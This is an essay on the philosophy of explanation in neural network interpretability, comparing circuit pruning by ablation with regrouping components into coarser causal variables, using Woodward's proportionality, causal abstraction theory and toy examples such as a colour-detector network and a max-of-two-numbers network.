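Woodward's main scientific example is a gas. The positions and speeds of its molecules affect its pressure, since making the molecules move faster raises it. But rearranging the molecules while keeping macroscopic variables such as temperature and volume fixed makes no difference to the pressure, apart from a vanishingly small set of exceptional arrangements. A few macroscopic variables can therefore replace the positions and speeds of all the molecules in an explanation of the pressure.

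Many arrangements of molecules can produce the same temperature, but we can ignore the arrangement only if all or nearly all of them have the same effect on whatever we want to explain. Woodward expects many explanations to fail to meet this condition. He thinks facts about neurons probably still matter to many psychological phenomena after we fix the psychological variables, and that an explanation that includes both neural and psychological variables would then be better than a purely psychological one.

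Whether a detail is conditionally irrelevant also depends on the effect. Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, describes a hook that can hold 20 pounds and a framed picture that weighs 32. Once we know that the picture weighs more than 20 pounds, its exact weight makes no difference to whether it falls. But the exact weight does matter if we also want to know the cost of shipping the picture. Woodward agrees that a model with several effects may need a finer variable than any one of them would require.

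### Why ablation and regrouping need different evidence

A researcher who ablates a component and sees no change in the network's behaviour has evidence that the component is unconditionally irrelevant, and can prune it. Regrouping several components into a coarser variable requires evidence of conditional irrelevance, which means that the components do affect the behaviour, but their individual values make no further difference once the coarser variable's value is fixed.

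On Woodward's definition, no detail can be irrelevant in both ways, because only something unconditionally relevant can count as conditionally irrelevant. A referee pointed out that this departs from probability theory, where unconditional irrelevance is a special case of conditional irrelevance. Woodward kept the definition because he wanted to pick out variables that matter to the effect but whose relevance other variables fully absorb. It follows that the components a researcher has most reason to regroup are components that an accurate pruning method has to keep. (In practice an ablation can miss a component's relevance, for instance when a backup takes over.)

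Franklin-Hall draws a related distinction between horizontal and vertical differences among explanations. An explanation of a car crash that cites the wet road differs horizontally from one that cites the driver's anger, because the road could have been wet or dry whatever the driver's mood. An explanation that cites a speed of 50 miles per hour differs vertically from one that cites a speed above 30, because a car cannot travel at 50 without exceeding 30. Franklin-Hall says that proportionality, as philosophers have formulated it, applies straightforwardly only to vertical differences, which are differences in how coarsely we describe a cause.

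Choosing which attention heads to keep is a horizontal choice, because a researcher can set one head's activation independently of the others. In GPT-2 small's task of picking the right name, a variable such as "the name to avoid" would be vertically related to the S-Inhibition Heads that carry this information, because nobody could change its value without changing something in those heads. Wang and colleagues' minimality test gave them a reason to keep each of the four S-Inhibition Heads, but it was not designed to show whether one variable could capture what all four contribute.

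This argument has a gap, because Franklin-Hall considers explanations that cite a single cause variable, and a circuit has many connected components. A circuit is closer to what Franklin-Hall calls a micro-explanation, such as one that describes how a car's engine works instead of just relating the pedal to the car's acceleration. The most natural way to extend proportionality to circuits is to apply it one stage at a time, asking how finely we need to describe the components at one stage to explain what happens at the next.

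### Eight shades and eight detectors

The difference is easy to count in a network with only one such stage. The network below is a made-up example based on Yablo's pigeon, not taken from the works discussed so far.

The network's input is a target in one of eight shades. Four of them are red (scarlet, crimson, maroon and ruby) and four are not (blue, cyan, green and yellow). Each shade has its own detector, which has the value 1 when the target is that shade and 0 otherwise. The output is "peck" when at least one red detector is on:

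$$\text{PECK} = d_{\text{scarlet}} \lor d_{\text{crimson}} \lor d_{\text{maroon}} \lor d_{\text{ruby}}$$

The symbol $\lor$ means "or". The four non-red detectors respond to their shades, but the output doesn't depend on them.

Suppose a researcher prunes this network by setting detectors to 0, and requires the circuit to give the same output as the full network on all eight shades. Ablating the non-red detectors does not change the output. Ablating the scarlet detector stops the network from pecking at scarlet targets, and the same is true of each of the other red detectors and its shade. So every faithful circuit contains all four red detectors, and the smallest contains no other detectors.

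This is also the only circuit that meets any of Hadad and colleagues' three strictest definitions of minimality, and greedy pruning finds it in one pass, whatever the order. So neither a weak definition nor an inefficient search explains the result.

The minimal circuit still distinguishes scarlet from crimson. The full network has eight possible patterns of detector activity, one for each shade. The circuit has four detectors, at most one of which is on, so it has five patterns. A single variable RED, which is 1 if any red detector is on and 0 otherwise, has two values.

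Woodward's four steps show that RED can replace the four detectors. Changing RED changes the output, so RED is relevant. Turning off the scarlet detector when the target is scarlet stops the pecking, so that detector is also relevant, as are the other three. If RED is held at 1 while the scarlet detector is turned off, another red detector, say the crimson one, has to come on, and the network still pecks. When RED is 0, all four detectors must be off, so there is nothing left to vary. Given RED, it therefore makes no difference to the output which red detector is on.

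The ablation test does not detect this because, in the same example, ablating the scarlet detector on a scarlet target also changes RED from 1 to 0. The test therefore never varies the shade while holding redness fixed. An interchange intervention can do so by giving all four red detectors the values they have on a crimson target while the network runs on a scarlet one. Two of the detectors change, but the output stays the same.

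Pruning did coarsen the description somewhat. The four non-red shades had four different states in the full network but share one in the circuit, with every detector off. Deleting detectors can merge shades here only in this way. Once a shade's detector is gone, a target of that shade leaves every remaining detector off, so the circuit outputs "not peck". That output is correct for blue and green but would be wrong for scarlet and crimson, so pruning can't merge the reds without making the circuit unfaithful.

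The number of components in a circuit can also fall without making the explanation coarser. If the researcher removes only the blue detector, the remaining seven still distinguish all eight shades, because blue is now the only shade that leaves every detector off. If the researcher instead starts from the minimal circuit and counts its four detectors as a single component, the number of components falls from four to one, but that component still has five possible states.

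| Description | Components | States distinguished |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 8 | 8 |
| Blue detector removed | 7 | 8 |
| Minimal circuit | 4 | 5 |
| Minimal circuit, counted as one block | 1 | 5 |
| The variable RED | 1 | 2 |

All five descriptions give the right output for every shade.

Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang (2024), in *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question*, discuss a variable much like the minimal circuit. They adopt a rule from earlier work by Chalupka and colleagues, which groups two states of a cause together exactly when bringing them about has the same effect:

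$$x_1 \sim x_2 \iff P(E \mid do(x_1)) = P(E \mid do(x_2))$$

Proportionality picks out the coarsest variable whose every value has a definite effect. In Sophie's case, that variable is red/not-red. Eberhardt and colleagues point out that a variable with the values scarlet, non-scarlet red and non-red also has definite effects on pecking, but is not proportional to it, because red/not-red is coarser and does equally well. The minimal circuit has five values instead of three, and it fails to be proportional for the same reason.

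Regrouping merges the reds, and it doesn't depend on pruning. Applying the rule above to the full network would reduce eight states to two without ablating anything. Pruning can still be a useful first step, since it leaves four detectors to regroup instead of eight, and in a real network it could greatly reduce the work.

### Testing on only two shades

Suppose the researcher tests the same network only on scarlet and blue targets. The network pecks at scarlet and not at blue, and the scarlet detector reproduces both results by itself, so the minimal circuit is now that one detector.

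This circuit is a quarter the size of the previous one. It distinguishes only two states, scarlet and everything else, so by a simple count of states it is as coarse as RED. But it draws the boundary in the wrong place. The full network pecks at crimson, maroon and ruby targets and the circuit does not, so the circuit is wrong about three of the eight shades.

The researcher has in effect followed Franklin-Hall's recipe, with blue in place of cyan. If the circuit is only meant to explain why the network pecks at scarlet and not at blue, everything it implies is true, and it satisfies (P) just as the scarlet/cyan variable does. But it falls short of (P*) because it leaves out how the output depends on the other six shades.

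If the researcher presents the circuit as a general explanation of when the network pecks, it gives wrong answers for some targets, which is worse than leaving them out. Woodward is inclined to count "the scarlet colour of the target causes the pigeon to peck" as true, because changing the target to blue, for instance, would stop the pecking. It is harder to be that charitable to a circuit, since anyone can run it on a crimson target and get the wrong output. Eberhardt and colleagues would call scarlet/not-scarlet an ambiguous cause variable, because some ways of making a target not scarlet lead to pecking and others don't.

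Defenders of small circuits would be right to blame the test set here, and they could make the same argument about Hadad and colleagues' less reliable image circuits. If the researcher adds the missing shades, pruning gives the four red detectors again. But more testing won't change the circuit further, because it is already right about every shade. It has a separate detector for each red because the network needs one for each.

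## The view that removing components is already a kind of abstraction

Pruning could not merge the four reds in the pigeon network, which seems to show that pruning and regrouping do different things. A defender of small circuits can object that this contrast is too sharp, because a description that omits a component no longer distinguishes states of the network that differ only in that component. By the ordinary definition of grain, that makes the description coarser. The mathematical theory of causal abstraction appears to support the objection, since leaving out variables is one of its basic steps from a detailed model to an abstract one.

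### Alignments and the three operations

Geiger and colleagues call the detailed model low-level and the simpler one high-level. An alignment between them sorts the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a possibly empty group for those the high-level model ignores. For each high-level variable, it also includes a map that turns the joint values of its group into a value of that variable. In their network for comparing two pairs of shapes, for instance, one map turns the activations of four neurons into "true" or "false".

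An alignment is only a proposed translation, and it may be a bad one. The high-level model $H$ is a constructive abstraction of the low-level model $L$ if the translation also works when someone intervenes:

$$\tau(\text{Solve}(L_i)) = \text{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L_i$ is the low-level model under an intervention $i$, and $\text{Solve}$ gives the resulting values of all its variables. The function $\tau$ translates those values into high-level ones, and $\omega$ translates the intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention first and carrying it out in the high-level model. Only interventions on whole groups of neurons count, since changing one neuron out of four may correspond to nothing in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues checked the shapes network by computer, including all 531,441 ways of choosing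 one base input and two source inputs, one source for each of the algorithm's two intermediate variables.

They then prove that every alignment is a composition of three operations:

1. Marginalization leaves out the variables in the ignored group.
2. Variable merge replaces each remaining group with a single variable, whose values are the joint values of the group.
3. Value merge treats some of those joint values as the same value.

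The proof is short because the alignment already specifies its three steps. The ignored group determines which variables to marginalize, the other groups determine which variables to merge, and the maps determine which values to merge.

Sometimes marginalization alone produces a clearly more abstract description. Bubble sort passes through a list repeatedly, comparing neighbouring numbers and swapping any that are out of order. Given the list 3, 1, 2, the first pass swaps 3 with 1 and then 3 with 2, which leaves 1, 2, 3. Geiger and colleagues' detailed model has variables for the list after each pass, the result of every comparison, and the number being carried along. Marginalizing the last two kinds gives a model that goes from 3, 1, 2 to 1, 2, 3 in one step. Someone who wants to know what a pass achieves, but not how, would prefer this model.

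The philosopher Michael Strevens offers a more general reason for treating removal and abstraction together. In *Depth* (2008), he starts with a causal model whose statements entail the event to be explained, then weakens the model as far as possible while it still entails the event. Deleting a statement weakens the model, and so does replacing an exact figure with a range. On this account, deletion is an extreme form of abstraction, and both must leave a model that entails the event.

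### Deletion as a limiting case of merging

Engineers who compress networks to reduce the computation they need have reached a similar view. *Neuron Merging* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) presents a method to compensate for what a network loses in pruning. Suppose one neuron's activation is always twice another's. The method can remove the first neuron, double its outgoing weights and add them to the second's, and the next layer still receives exactly the same input. When the match is imperfect, the compensation is approximate, and a threshold determines how similar two neurons must be for the method to compensate at all. If no removed neuron passes the threshold, the result is ordinary pruning, which Kim and colleagues therefore call a special case of merging.

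Fotopoulos, Maragos and Misiakos (2024) make the same point in *TropNNC*. Their method sorts neurons into clusters and replaces each cluster with one representative neuron. They observe that a pruning method that keeps $K$ neurons implicitly uses $K + 1$ clusters. Each surviving neuron is its own cluster, and all the removed neurons form one extra cluster, whose representative has weights of zero.

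This is correct, but it supports the view less than it seems to. The removed neurons may have nothing in common except that someone judged them unimportant, and their representative has no effect on anything. The variable RED in the pigeon network, by contrast, keeps the effect of the four detectors it replaces. Fotopoulos and colleagues argue that merging works well only if the neurons within each cluster resemble one another, and that pruning by importance is not designed to produce such clusters.

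### Replacing a unit and testing the result

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) develops the view much further. It argues that pruning whole units and constructing causal abstractions differ less in what researchers do to the network than in how faithful the result must be to the original. A network pruned to save computing time needs to keep performing its task, while an abstraction must also respond to interventions as the original does.

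In both cases, according to Asiaee, the basic operation is to replace a unit's mechanism. The researcher picks the units in a layer to retain, and replaces each of the others either with a constant or with a weighted sum of the retained units plus a constant. In the first case the next layer receives the same contribution from the replaced unit whatever the input, so the researcher can move that contribution into the next layer's biases, the fixed numbers that its neurons add to their inputs:

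$$b' = b + c\,w_j$$

where $c$ is the constant, $w_j$ is the list of the unit's outgoing weights, and $b$ and $b'$ are the old and new biases. If a unit is held at 0.5 and its weight to some neuron is 4, that neuron's bias rises by 2, and the unit can go. When $c$ is the unit's average activation, this amounts to making a mean ablation permanent. A weighted sum works similarly, except that the unit's outgoing weights also have to be shared out among the retained units.

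The result is both a smaller network and a simpler causal model. A projection translates the original model into the simplified one by keeping the activations of the retained units and discarding the rest. To test the simplified model, Asiaee runs both networks on a base input, overwrites the same subset of retained units in each with activations from a source input, and checks whether the two networks predict the same class. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of cases in which they do. Because the projection is fixed in advance, a high score cannot come from an alignment flexible enough to fit almost anything.

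Asiaee also proves a guarantee for this accuracy. Replacing units shifts the network's logits a little, but the predicted class changes only if the shift is large enough to overcome the top class's lead, called the margin. If no logit moves by more than $\epsilon$ and the margin is larger than $2\epsilon$, the prediction stays the same. It follows that, for any positive $\epsilon$,

$$A \geq 1 - M(2\epsilon) - \frac{D}{\epsilon^2}$$

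where $A$ is the interchange-intervention accuracy, $M(2\epsilon)$ is the probability that the margin is $2\epsilon$ or less, and $D$ is the expected squared change in the logits. If the margin is never below some number $\gamma$, this simplifies to $A \geq 1 - 4D/\gamma^2$. With margins of at least 2 and $D$ equal to 0.05, for instance, the two networks must agree at least 95% of the time. Since $D$ is also something a pruning method can try to keep small, the same quantity can guide the pruning and certify the abstraction. The guarantee becomes useless when many margins are close to zero.

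In practice, agreement dropped quickly as Asiaee removed units from the last hidden layer of two image classifiers. These are the results when the method chose units by their estimated effect on the logits:

| Units kept | Agreement, small network on CIFAR-10 | Agreement, ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85.8% | 62.8% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 36.9% |
| 25% | 48.3% | 15.9% |

An existing method that keeps the units whose activations vary most came within three percentage points of every figure. Replacing units with weighted sums did much worse than replacing them with averages. On the small network with three-quarters of the units kept, the weighted-sum version agreed with the original only 38.8% of the time, worse than choosing units at random.

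A different test clearly separated the two selection methods. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero in place of any negative number, multiplying a unit's activation by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes how much the activation varies but not what the network computes. After Asiaee rescaled the units by random factors between 0.01 and 100, the variance-based method chose largely different units in the small network. The overlap between the old and new selections was 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, about what two random selections would have. The method based on logits chose the same units every time. This matters a good deal to anyone who reads a pruned network as an explanation, because two networks that do the same thing, unit for unit, shouldn't receive different explanations just because their activations are scaled differently.

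Asiaee also had good reason to look beyond task accuracy. In one block of an image-recognition transformer, Asiaee removed up to three-quarters of the hidden units and then briefly retrained the network. With every method of selecting units, including random choice, accuracy ended within 0.7 percentage points of the original 84.62%.

A pruned network can be a causal abstraction of the original, and researchers can measure how good an abstraction it is. But the projection leaves every retained activation unchanged, as a real number with as many possible values as before. Interchange-intervention accuracy doesn't reward a coarser description either, since the unpruned network would score 100% when compared with itself.

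### The maximum of two numbers

Geiger and colleagues illustrate their three operations with a small network that computes the larger of two positive numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It has three hidden units:

$$Y_1 = \max(x_1 - x_2,\ 0), \qquad Y_2 = \max(x_2 - x_1,\ 0), \qquad Y_3 = \max(x_1 + x_2,\ 0)$$

The output is $\tfrac{1}{2}(Y_1 + Y_2 + Y_3)$. Since the inputs are positive, $Y_3$ is their sum. At most one of $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ is above zero, and they add up to the absolute difference between the inputs. Adding this difference to the sum and halving the result gives the larger input. For inputs 5 and 3, the hidden units are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5.

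| Operation | Hidden variables | Rule for the output | Output for 5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $Y_1 = 2$, $Y_2 = 0$, $Y_3 = 8$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}(Y_1 + Y_2 + Y_3)$ | 5 |
| Marginalize $Y_3$ | $Y_1 = 2$, $Y_2 = 0$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}(Y_1 + Y_2 + x_1 + x_2)$ | 5 |
| Merge $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ | $Y^* = (2, 0)$ | Same rule, applied to the pair | 5 |
| Merge the values of $Y^*$ | $Y^* = 1$ | $x_1$ if $Y^* = 1$, $x_2$ if $Y^* = 0$ | 5 |

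The last step sets $Y^*$ to 1 when $Y_1$ is greater than 0, and to 0 otherwise. (Geiger and colleagues print the condition as $Y_1$ being at least 0, but that always holds.) Anyone can follow the remaining procedure, which checks whether the first number is larger and outputs the first number if so, or the second if not.

This final model gives the right output for every pair of inputs. Geiger and colleagues present it as a constructive abstraction, but it is less accurate about interventions on the hidden units. Suppose we run the network on 5 and 3 but give $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ the values they would have for 3 and 5, which are 0 and 2. The network adds 0, 2 and 8 and halves the total, so it still outputs 5. The same intervention sets $Y^*$ to 0 in the binary model, which then outputs 3.

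A different value merge avoids the mismatch. Let $D$ be $Y_1 + Y_2$, the size of the difference between the inputs, and let the output be $\tfrac{1}{2}(D + x_1 + x_2)$. The intervention leaves $D$ at 2, so the output is 5 in both models. In Woodward's terms, the individual values of $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are irrelevant conditional on $D$, since only their sum affects the output. This model is more complex than the binary one because $D$ is a number rather than a yes-or-no variable, but it has one hidden variable instead of three and remains accurate under interventions.

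### Marginalization and ablation

Marginalizing $Y_3$ was harmless in this example, but ablating it can produce wrong answers. With $Y_3$ set to 0, the inputs 5 and 3 give an output of 1. Holding $Y_3$ at another constant, such as its average, gives the right answer only for pairs of inputs with that sum.

Asiaee's more flexible replacement fails here too, because it can use only retained units in the same layer. The inputs 9 and 7 give $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ the same values as 5 and 3 do, but $Y_3$ is 16 instead of 8. No function of $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ can produce both values of $Y_3$.

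The other two units can't be pruned without causing errors either. Ablating $Y_1$ changes the output for 5 and 3 from 5 to 4. Ablating $Y_2$ has no effect for those inputs, because $Y_2$ is already 0, but it causes the same error for 3 and 5. So the smallest circuit that is faithful over all inputs is the entire hidden layer. Someone who only pruned would conclude that the network has no simpler description, although a model with one hidden variable exists.

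Marginalizing $Y_3$ preserves the influence that passes through it. We substitute its rule into the rule for the output, so the output now depends directly on the two inputs, which have the same effect as before. The result is a shorter description of the same network, with one intermediate stage left out. When we ablate $Y_3$, we override its rule, so the inputs can no longer affect the output through it, and the result is a different network.

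The algorithm for the shapes network leaves out the whole second hidden layer, and Geiger and colleagues marginalize all eight of its neurons. Yet every signal from the inputs to the output passes through that layer. Ablating it to zero would put both output neurons at 0, and the network would answer "false" whatever the shapes. Bubble sort likewise depends on the comparisons that the abstract model omits. If their results were fixed in advance, each pass would rearrange every list of a given length in the same way.

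Ablation and marginalization give the same result when a component has no influence on the rest of the network. In the pigeon network, the blue detector affects nothing, so it makes no difference whether a researcher deletes it from the description or from the network. The view is right that pruning can be a form of abstraction, but pruning covers only the easy case of marginalization, where a component's influence is absent or small enough to ignore. Marginalization is also only one of the three operations.

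Marginalization also does not change the grain of what remains, because by Geiger and colleagues' definition every variable that survives it keeps all of its values. They say that both marginalization and value merge are related to the philosophical problem of choosing variables, but they discuss Yablo's pigeon and the demand for proportionality under value merge. Merging scarlet with crimson is a value merge. Leaving variables out can merge the two shades only if the omitted variables are the only ones that distinguished them.

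Strevens's procedure leads to much the same verdict, even though it treats deletion as a kind of abstraction. The procedure is to keep weakening the model for as long as it still entails the event. When no more components can be deleted, we must still check whether the statements about the remaining ones are more specific than necessary. In the pigeon network, we would replace "the scarlet detector is on" with "a red detector is on" if the weaker statement also entails a peck. A minimal circuit would therefore be a stage in the procedure, and would be the end of it only if the statements about its components happened to be no more specific than necessary.

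### A circuit claim as a causal model

Geiger and colleagues also translate the claim that a circuit is responsible for a behaviour into the language of causal abstraction. The high-level model has three variables. One is the input $x$, another is the output, and the third is a variable $z$ that records whether someone has severed all the connections outside the circuit. The rule for the output is

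$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} N(x) & \text{if } z = 0 \\ B(x) & \text{if } z = 1 \end{cases}$$

where $N(x)$ is what the full network outputs and $B(x)$ is the behaviour that the circuit is supposed to preserve. (When $z$ is 1, the output is undefined for inputs that are not part of the task.) This simple model is an accurate abstraction of the network exactly when the circuit preserves the behaviour.

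None of the three variables represents anything the circuit computes. When GPT-2 small has to choose the right name, for instance, the three-variable model would have no variable for which name occurs twice or which name to avoid. Geiger and colleagues make a similar point about concept erasure, in which researchers ablate part of a network to remove its information about a concept, such as "dog". They say these experiments are meant to test whether the network uses the concept, but do not describe how.

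The size of the circuit also doesn't affect how abstract the explanation is. Suppose one research team finds a circuit of 26 heads and another finds one of 15 that preserves exactly the same behaviour. The two claims translate into the same three-variable model, with the same rule for the output. They differ only in which connections someone has to sever to set $z$ to 1. By ablation, then, both teams have established equally abstract accounts of the computation, though the smaller circuit locates it more narrowly, which may be valuable for other reasons.

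Defenders of circuits could fairly reply that researchers rarely stop at removing components. Wang and colleagues' three-step algorithm has intermediate stages that the three-variable model lacks, but they identified those stages by studying what the heads do. Ablating everything outside the circuit supports the claim that the 26 heads are enough for most of the behaviour, and it would support that claim equally well if the heads used a different algorithm. Geiger and colleagues find that even causal scrubbing, a stricter test that starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm, reduces to the same three variables.

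### Pruned and merged networks compared

Several experiments suggest that it matters a great deal whether an engineer shrinks a network by removing neurons or by merging them, at least when the network has to become much smaller. If removing and merging were the same operation, the choice should make little difference for a given final size.

One of the largest gaps comes from Fotopoulos and colleagues. Their method groups similar channels (the convolutional counterpart of neurons) into clusters and combines the channels in each cluster. They compared it with an earlier method, CUP, which keeps one channel from each cluster and drops the others. Both methods reduced VGG, an image classifier, from 14.7 million parameters to 3.61 million without retraining. The original network classified 93.64% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Accuracy was 93.02% after combining channels and 16.02% after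 CUP. The two methods also form their clusters somewhat differently, which may explain part of the gap. On another network, ResNet18, the advantage was smaller, and both methods lost a lot of accuracy at the strongest compression.

Kim and colleagues had earlier reported that merging preserved a network's layer outputs better than pruning to the same size. Their merged version of a similar network kept 93.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 64% fewer parameters, again without retraining.

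Merging can also do harm. Morelli and Eckstein (2026), in *Partial Fusion of Neural Networks*, distinguish two ways a smaller network loses accuracy: deleting a neuron removes a step of the processing, and combining two neurons blurs two steps together. They shrank a small network for recognising handwritten digits in three ways. The first deleted neurons. The second chose the survivors in the same way but then merged every original neuron into one of them. The third, which did best, sorted the neurons into clusters, so that unusual neurons could stay separate while similar ones were combined. Morelli and Eckstein suggest that deletion does more damage at some levels of compression and blurring does more at others, and that clustering can balance the two. On a VGG network, both merging methods did better than deletion alone, and clustering was only slightly better than the second method.

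In the most recent of these experiments, Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026) explicitly treat merging as a way of coarse-graining a network. For *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, they trained ten small networks on handwritten digits and repeated the experiment with pictures of clothing. They replaced each cluster of neurons with one neuron. Their best method fitted that neuron to the cluster's average activation on 10,000 training images, counting neurons with larger outgoing weights more heavily. At strong compression, the merged networks were considerably more accurate than pruned networks of the same size, though the difference was smaller for clothing.

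Kuniya and Ohkubo also compared two ways of forming the clusters. When they removed many neurons, grouping them by their weights worked better than grouping them by their responses to the images. The weights included the outgoing ones, which determine how a neuron's activation affects the next layer. This suggests a possible link to proportionality, which also groups states by their effects. But the weights also included the incoming ones, and the experiment did not separate the contributions of the two.

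These results count against treating removal and merging as interchangeable. They also suggest that trained networks often contain groups of neurons that one neuron can approximately replace, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to regroup them. They are much weaker evidence that merging makes a network easier to understand, because all four papers evaluated the smaller networks mainly by accuracy or by how well they reproduced the original's outputs. None tested whether people could explain or predict a merged network better than a pruned one, or whether a merged neuron behaves like a variable in some simpler algorithm when someone intervenes on it.

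A merged neuron still has a continuous range of activations and many weights. If it combines two steps that had different functions, it may be harder to interpret than either of the neurons it replaced, even if the network stays accurate. Accuracy at a given size can therefore show that merging preserves information that deletion destroys, but it doesn't show whether the merged neurons are the right variables for an explanation.

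## The view that a fine-grained circuit is no worse an explanation

The case for regrouping depends on the assumption that an explanation is worse if it distinguishes states that have the same effect. Someone could deny this. The minimal circuit for the pigeon network has a separate detector for each of the four reds, but anyone who studies it can find out that all four lead to pecking. On this view, a fine-grained circuit that captures every dependence explains the behaviour as well as a coarser description does, and its extra distinctions are at most uneconomical.

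### A specific cause and a general rule

The best support for this view is Woodward's concession that a variable with one value for each shade can satisfy (P*) as well as red/not-red does. (P*) therefore permits coarse variables but does not require them. Woodward's concession assumes that the explanation also includes a function that assigns "peck" to each red shade and "not peck" to all the others, which corrects for the variable's needless distinctions. Woodward thinks such an explanation is at worst less economical.

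Hitchcock makes a similar argument about the picture that weighs 32 pounds and falls from a hook that can hold 20. Let $W$ be the picture's weight, and let $F$ be 1 if it falls and 0 if it does not. The explanation then has three lines:

$$W = 32, \qquad F = g(W), \qquad F = 1$$

The function $g$ gives 1 for any weight above 20 and 0 otherwise. The first line states what happened, the second states how falling depends on weight, and the third follows from them. Hitchcock thinks philosophers who insist on citing "more than 20 pounds" have tacitly assumed that a single phrase must state both what happened and how falling depends on weight.

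Hitchcock even prefers the exact weight, because a variable for "more than 20 pounds" suits only one kind of hook, while the exact weight can appear in many causal relationships. Woodward agrees with much of this in his reply, but adds that some sciences have families of coarse variables that suit one another, such as the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas. None of these is tailored to a single effect.

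A function that gives 6 for both 3 and 22 supports the same view. Shapiro and Sober used it in *Against proportionality* (2012) to attack the requirement that a causal statement include no more than is necessary for the effect. The statement that an input of 3 caused the output to be 6 is true, but it breaks this requirement because 22 would also have given 6. The rule for grouping causes that Eberhardt and colleagues adopt would merge 3 and 22 into one value, but anyone who has the function already knows that they have the same effect.

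All three examples include a function, and the concession depends on it. Without the function, an explanation that cites scarlet leaves open whether crimson would also have led to pecking. The function sorts the shades into those that lead to pecking and those that do not, as the variable red/not-red does. The fine-grained explanation does as well as the coarse one because it contains the same grouping. A list of components and connections is not yet an explanation of this kind.

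### Relevant details

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about mechanistic explanation, which accounts for a phenomenon by describing parts and how they work together. Critics accused those who study it of believing that more detail always improves an explanation. Carl Craver and David Kaplan answer that only relevant detail does. Kohar quotes their standard, Salmon-completeness, in *mechanistic explanatory texts*. A description of a mechanism is Salmon-complete if it includes all and only the factors relevant to why one thing happened rather than another.

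If a factor is relevant whenever changing it can change the outcome, then in the pigeon network this standard includes the four red detectors and excludes the non-red ones. It therefore supports the minimal circuit and gives no reason to merge the red detectors. It would favour a single variable for redness only if "relevant" meant able to change the outcome while redness is held fixed.

Arnon Levy, whom Kohar also quotes, complained that mechanists had no category for models that leave out structure on purpose, and that they tended to treat Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse as an unfinished sketch when its abstraction might be part of what makes it explanatory. Craver gives a more modest reason for leaving things out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he denies that more detail is always better, and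 points out that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that people omit details for legitimate pragmatic reasons. This is close to the view that fine grain makes an explanation harder to use but no worse as an explanation.

### Lumping causes together

If coarser explanations were always better, it would be hard to know how coarse an explanation should be. Franklin-Hall supposes that the pigeon would also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. We could then define a variable with two values, one for "a red target, food, tickling or stimulation" and one for "none of these". This variable matches pecking one to one and covers more circumstances than red/not-red does, so it ranks higher under proportionality combined with exhaustivity.

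Ecologists might explain a drop in the number of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes. By the same reasoning, they ought to say instead that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens. Franklin-Hall says explanations that list alternatives like this suffer from "explanatory hypoxia", because they reveal hardly anything about what happened.

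Woodward replies that lumping the causes together represents separate variables as different values of one variable. Masses of 10 and 20 kilograms are values of one variable because a cannonball can't have both. But someone can tickle a pigeon whether or not it is looking at a red target, so tickling and colour are separate variables. They also act through pathways that can break separately. A blindfolded pigeon no longer responds to red targets but still responds to tickling. A diagram with an arrow from each cause can represent the blindfold by deleting one arrow, whereas a diagram with the lumped variable has only one arrow to delete. The lumped diagram therefore omits a dependence that exists, which is a defect under (P*).

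Franklin-Hall anticipated this kind of reply and warned that it would not help anyone show that high-level explanations are better. Once explanations with many variables are allowed, the most detailed one is best, because it answers every question the others answer and also questions about what happens when an intermediate step fails. A defender of fine-grained circuits can welcome this result. The survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out that Woodward's proposal still needs precise criteria for what counts as a separate pathway. In a neural network, the criterion of independent control is easy to meet, perhaps too easy, since a researcher can overwrite any neuron without changing the others in its layer.

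### Damage to one of several heads

Researchers can also ablate attention heads one at a time, so heads that do the same job count as separate variables on Woodward's test. In a made-up case, three heads, A, B and C, all copy the right name to the output. They add 5, 3 and 1 to the right name's lead over the wrong name, and the rest of the model subtracts 2. If $S$ is the sum of the three contributions, the lead is $S - 2$. In this example, ablating a head sets its contribution to 0, and no backup heads compensate.

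| Heads ablated | $S$ | Lead of the right name | Name the model outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | Right |
| A | 4 | 2 | Right |
| B | 6 | 4 | Right |
| C | 8 | 6 | Right |
| A and B | 1 | −1 | Wrong |
| A and C | 3 | 1 | Right |
| B and C | 5 | 3 | Right |

A researcher who merges the three heads into $S$ can still predict the lead from any value of $S$. But to work out what happens if B fails, they need B's share of the total, which a model with three separate variables includes and the merged model doesn't.

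The redness variable in the pigeon network has the same limitation. If the scarlet detector breaks, the network stops pecking at scarlet targets but still pecks at crimson ones. A model that contains only redness and pecking cannot represent this. The shades are still conditionally irrelevant to the pecking, but the damage occurs at an earlier stage, where the detectors determine whether the redness variable is on. A model could include both the detectors and redness, or both the heads and $S$, but it would then have more variables than the fine-grained model.

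How much a merger loses depends on the explanandum. To explain which name the model outputs, we only need to know whether $S$ is above 2, so a variable with two values is enough. That variable is too coarse to explain the exact lead, because it has the same value when $S$ is 4 as when $S$ is 9, although the leads are 2 and 7. We need $S$ itself to explain the exact lead, but not the separate contributions. To explain how the lead responds to damage, we need all three heads. Woodward accepts that the choice of explanandum partly reflects what investigators want to know, and thinks no theory of explanation can avoid this.

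The same issue arises for GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues judged their 26-head circuit by how far the right name's score exceeded the wrong name's, on average. Their three-step algorithm gives a name but doesn't predict the size of that lead, so it isn't simply a coarser explanation of the same thing. It would be unfair to criticise the circuit for including detail that only the scores require, or the algorithm for failing to predict the scores.

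The model with separate heads does at least as well on (P*) as the merged models for all three explananda, and better for damage. If its fine grain is a fault, the reason can't be that the model leaves out a dependence.

### Displaying the dependence

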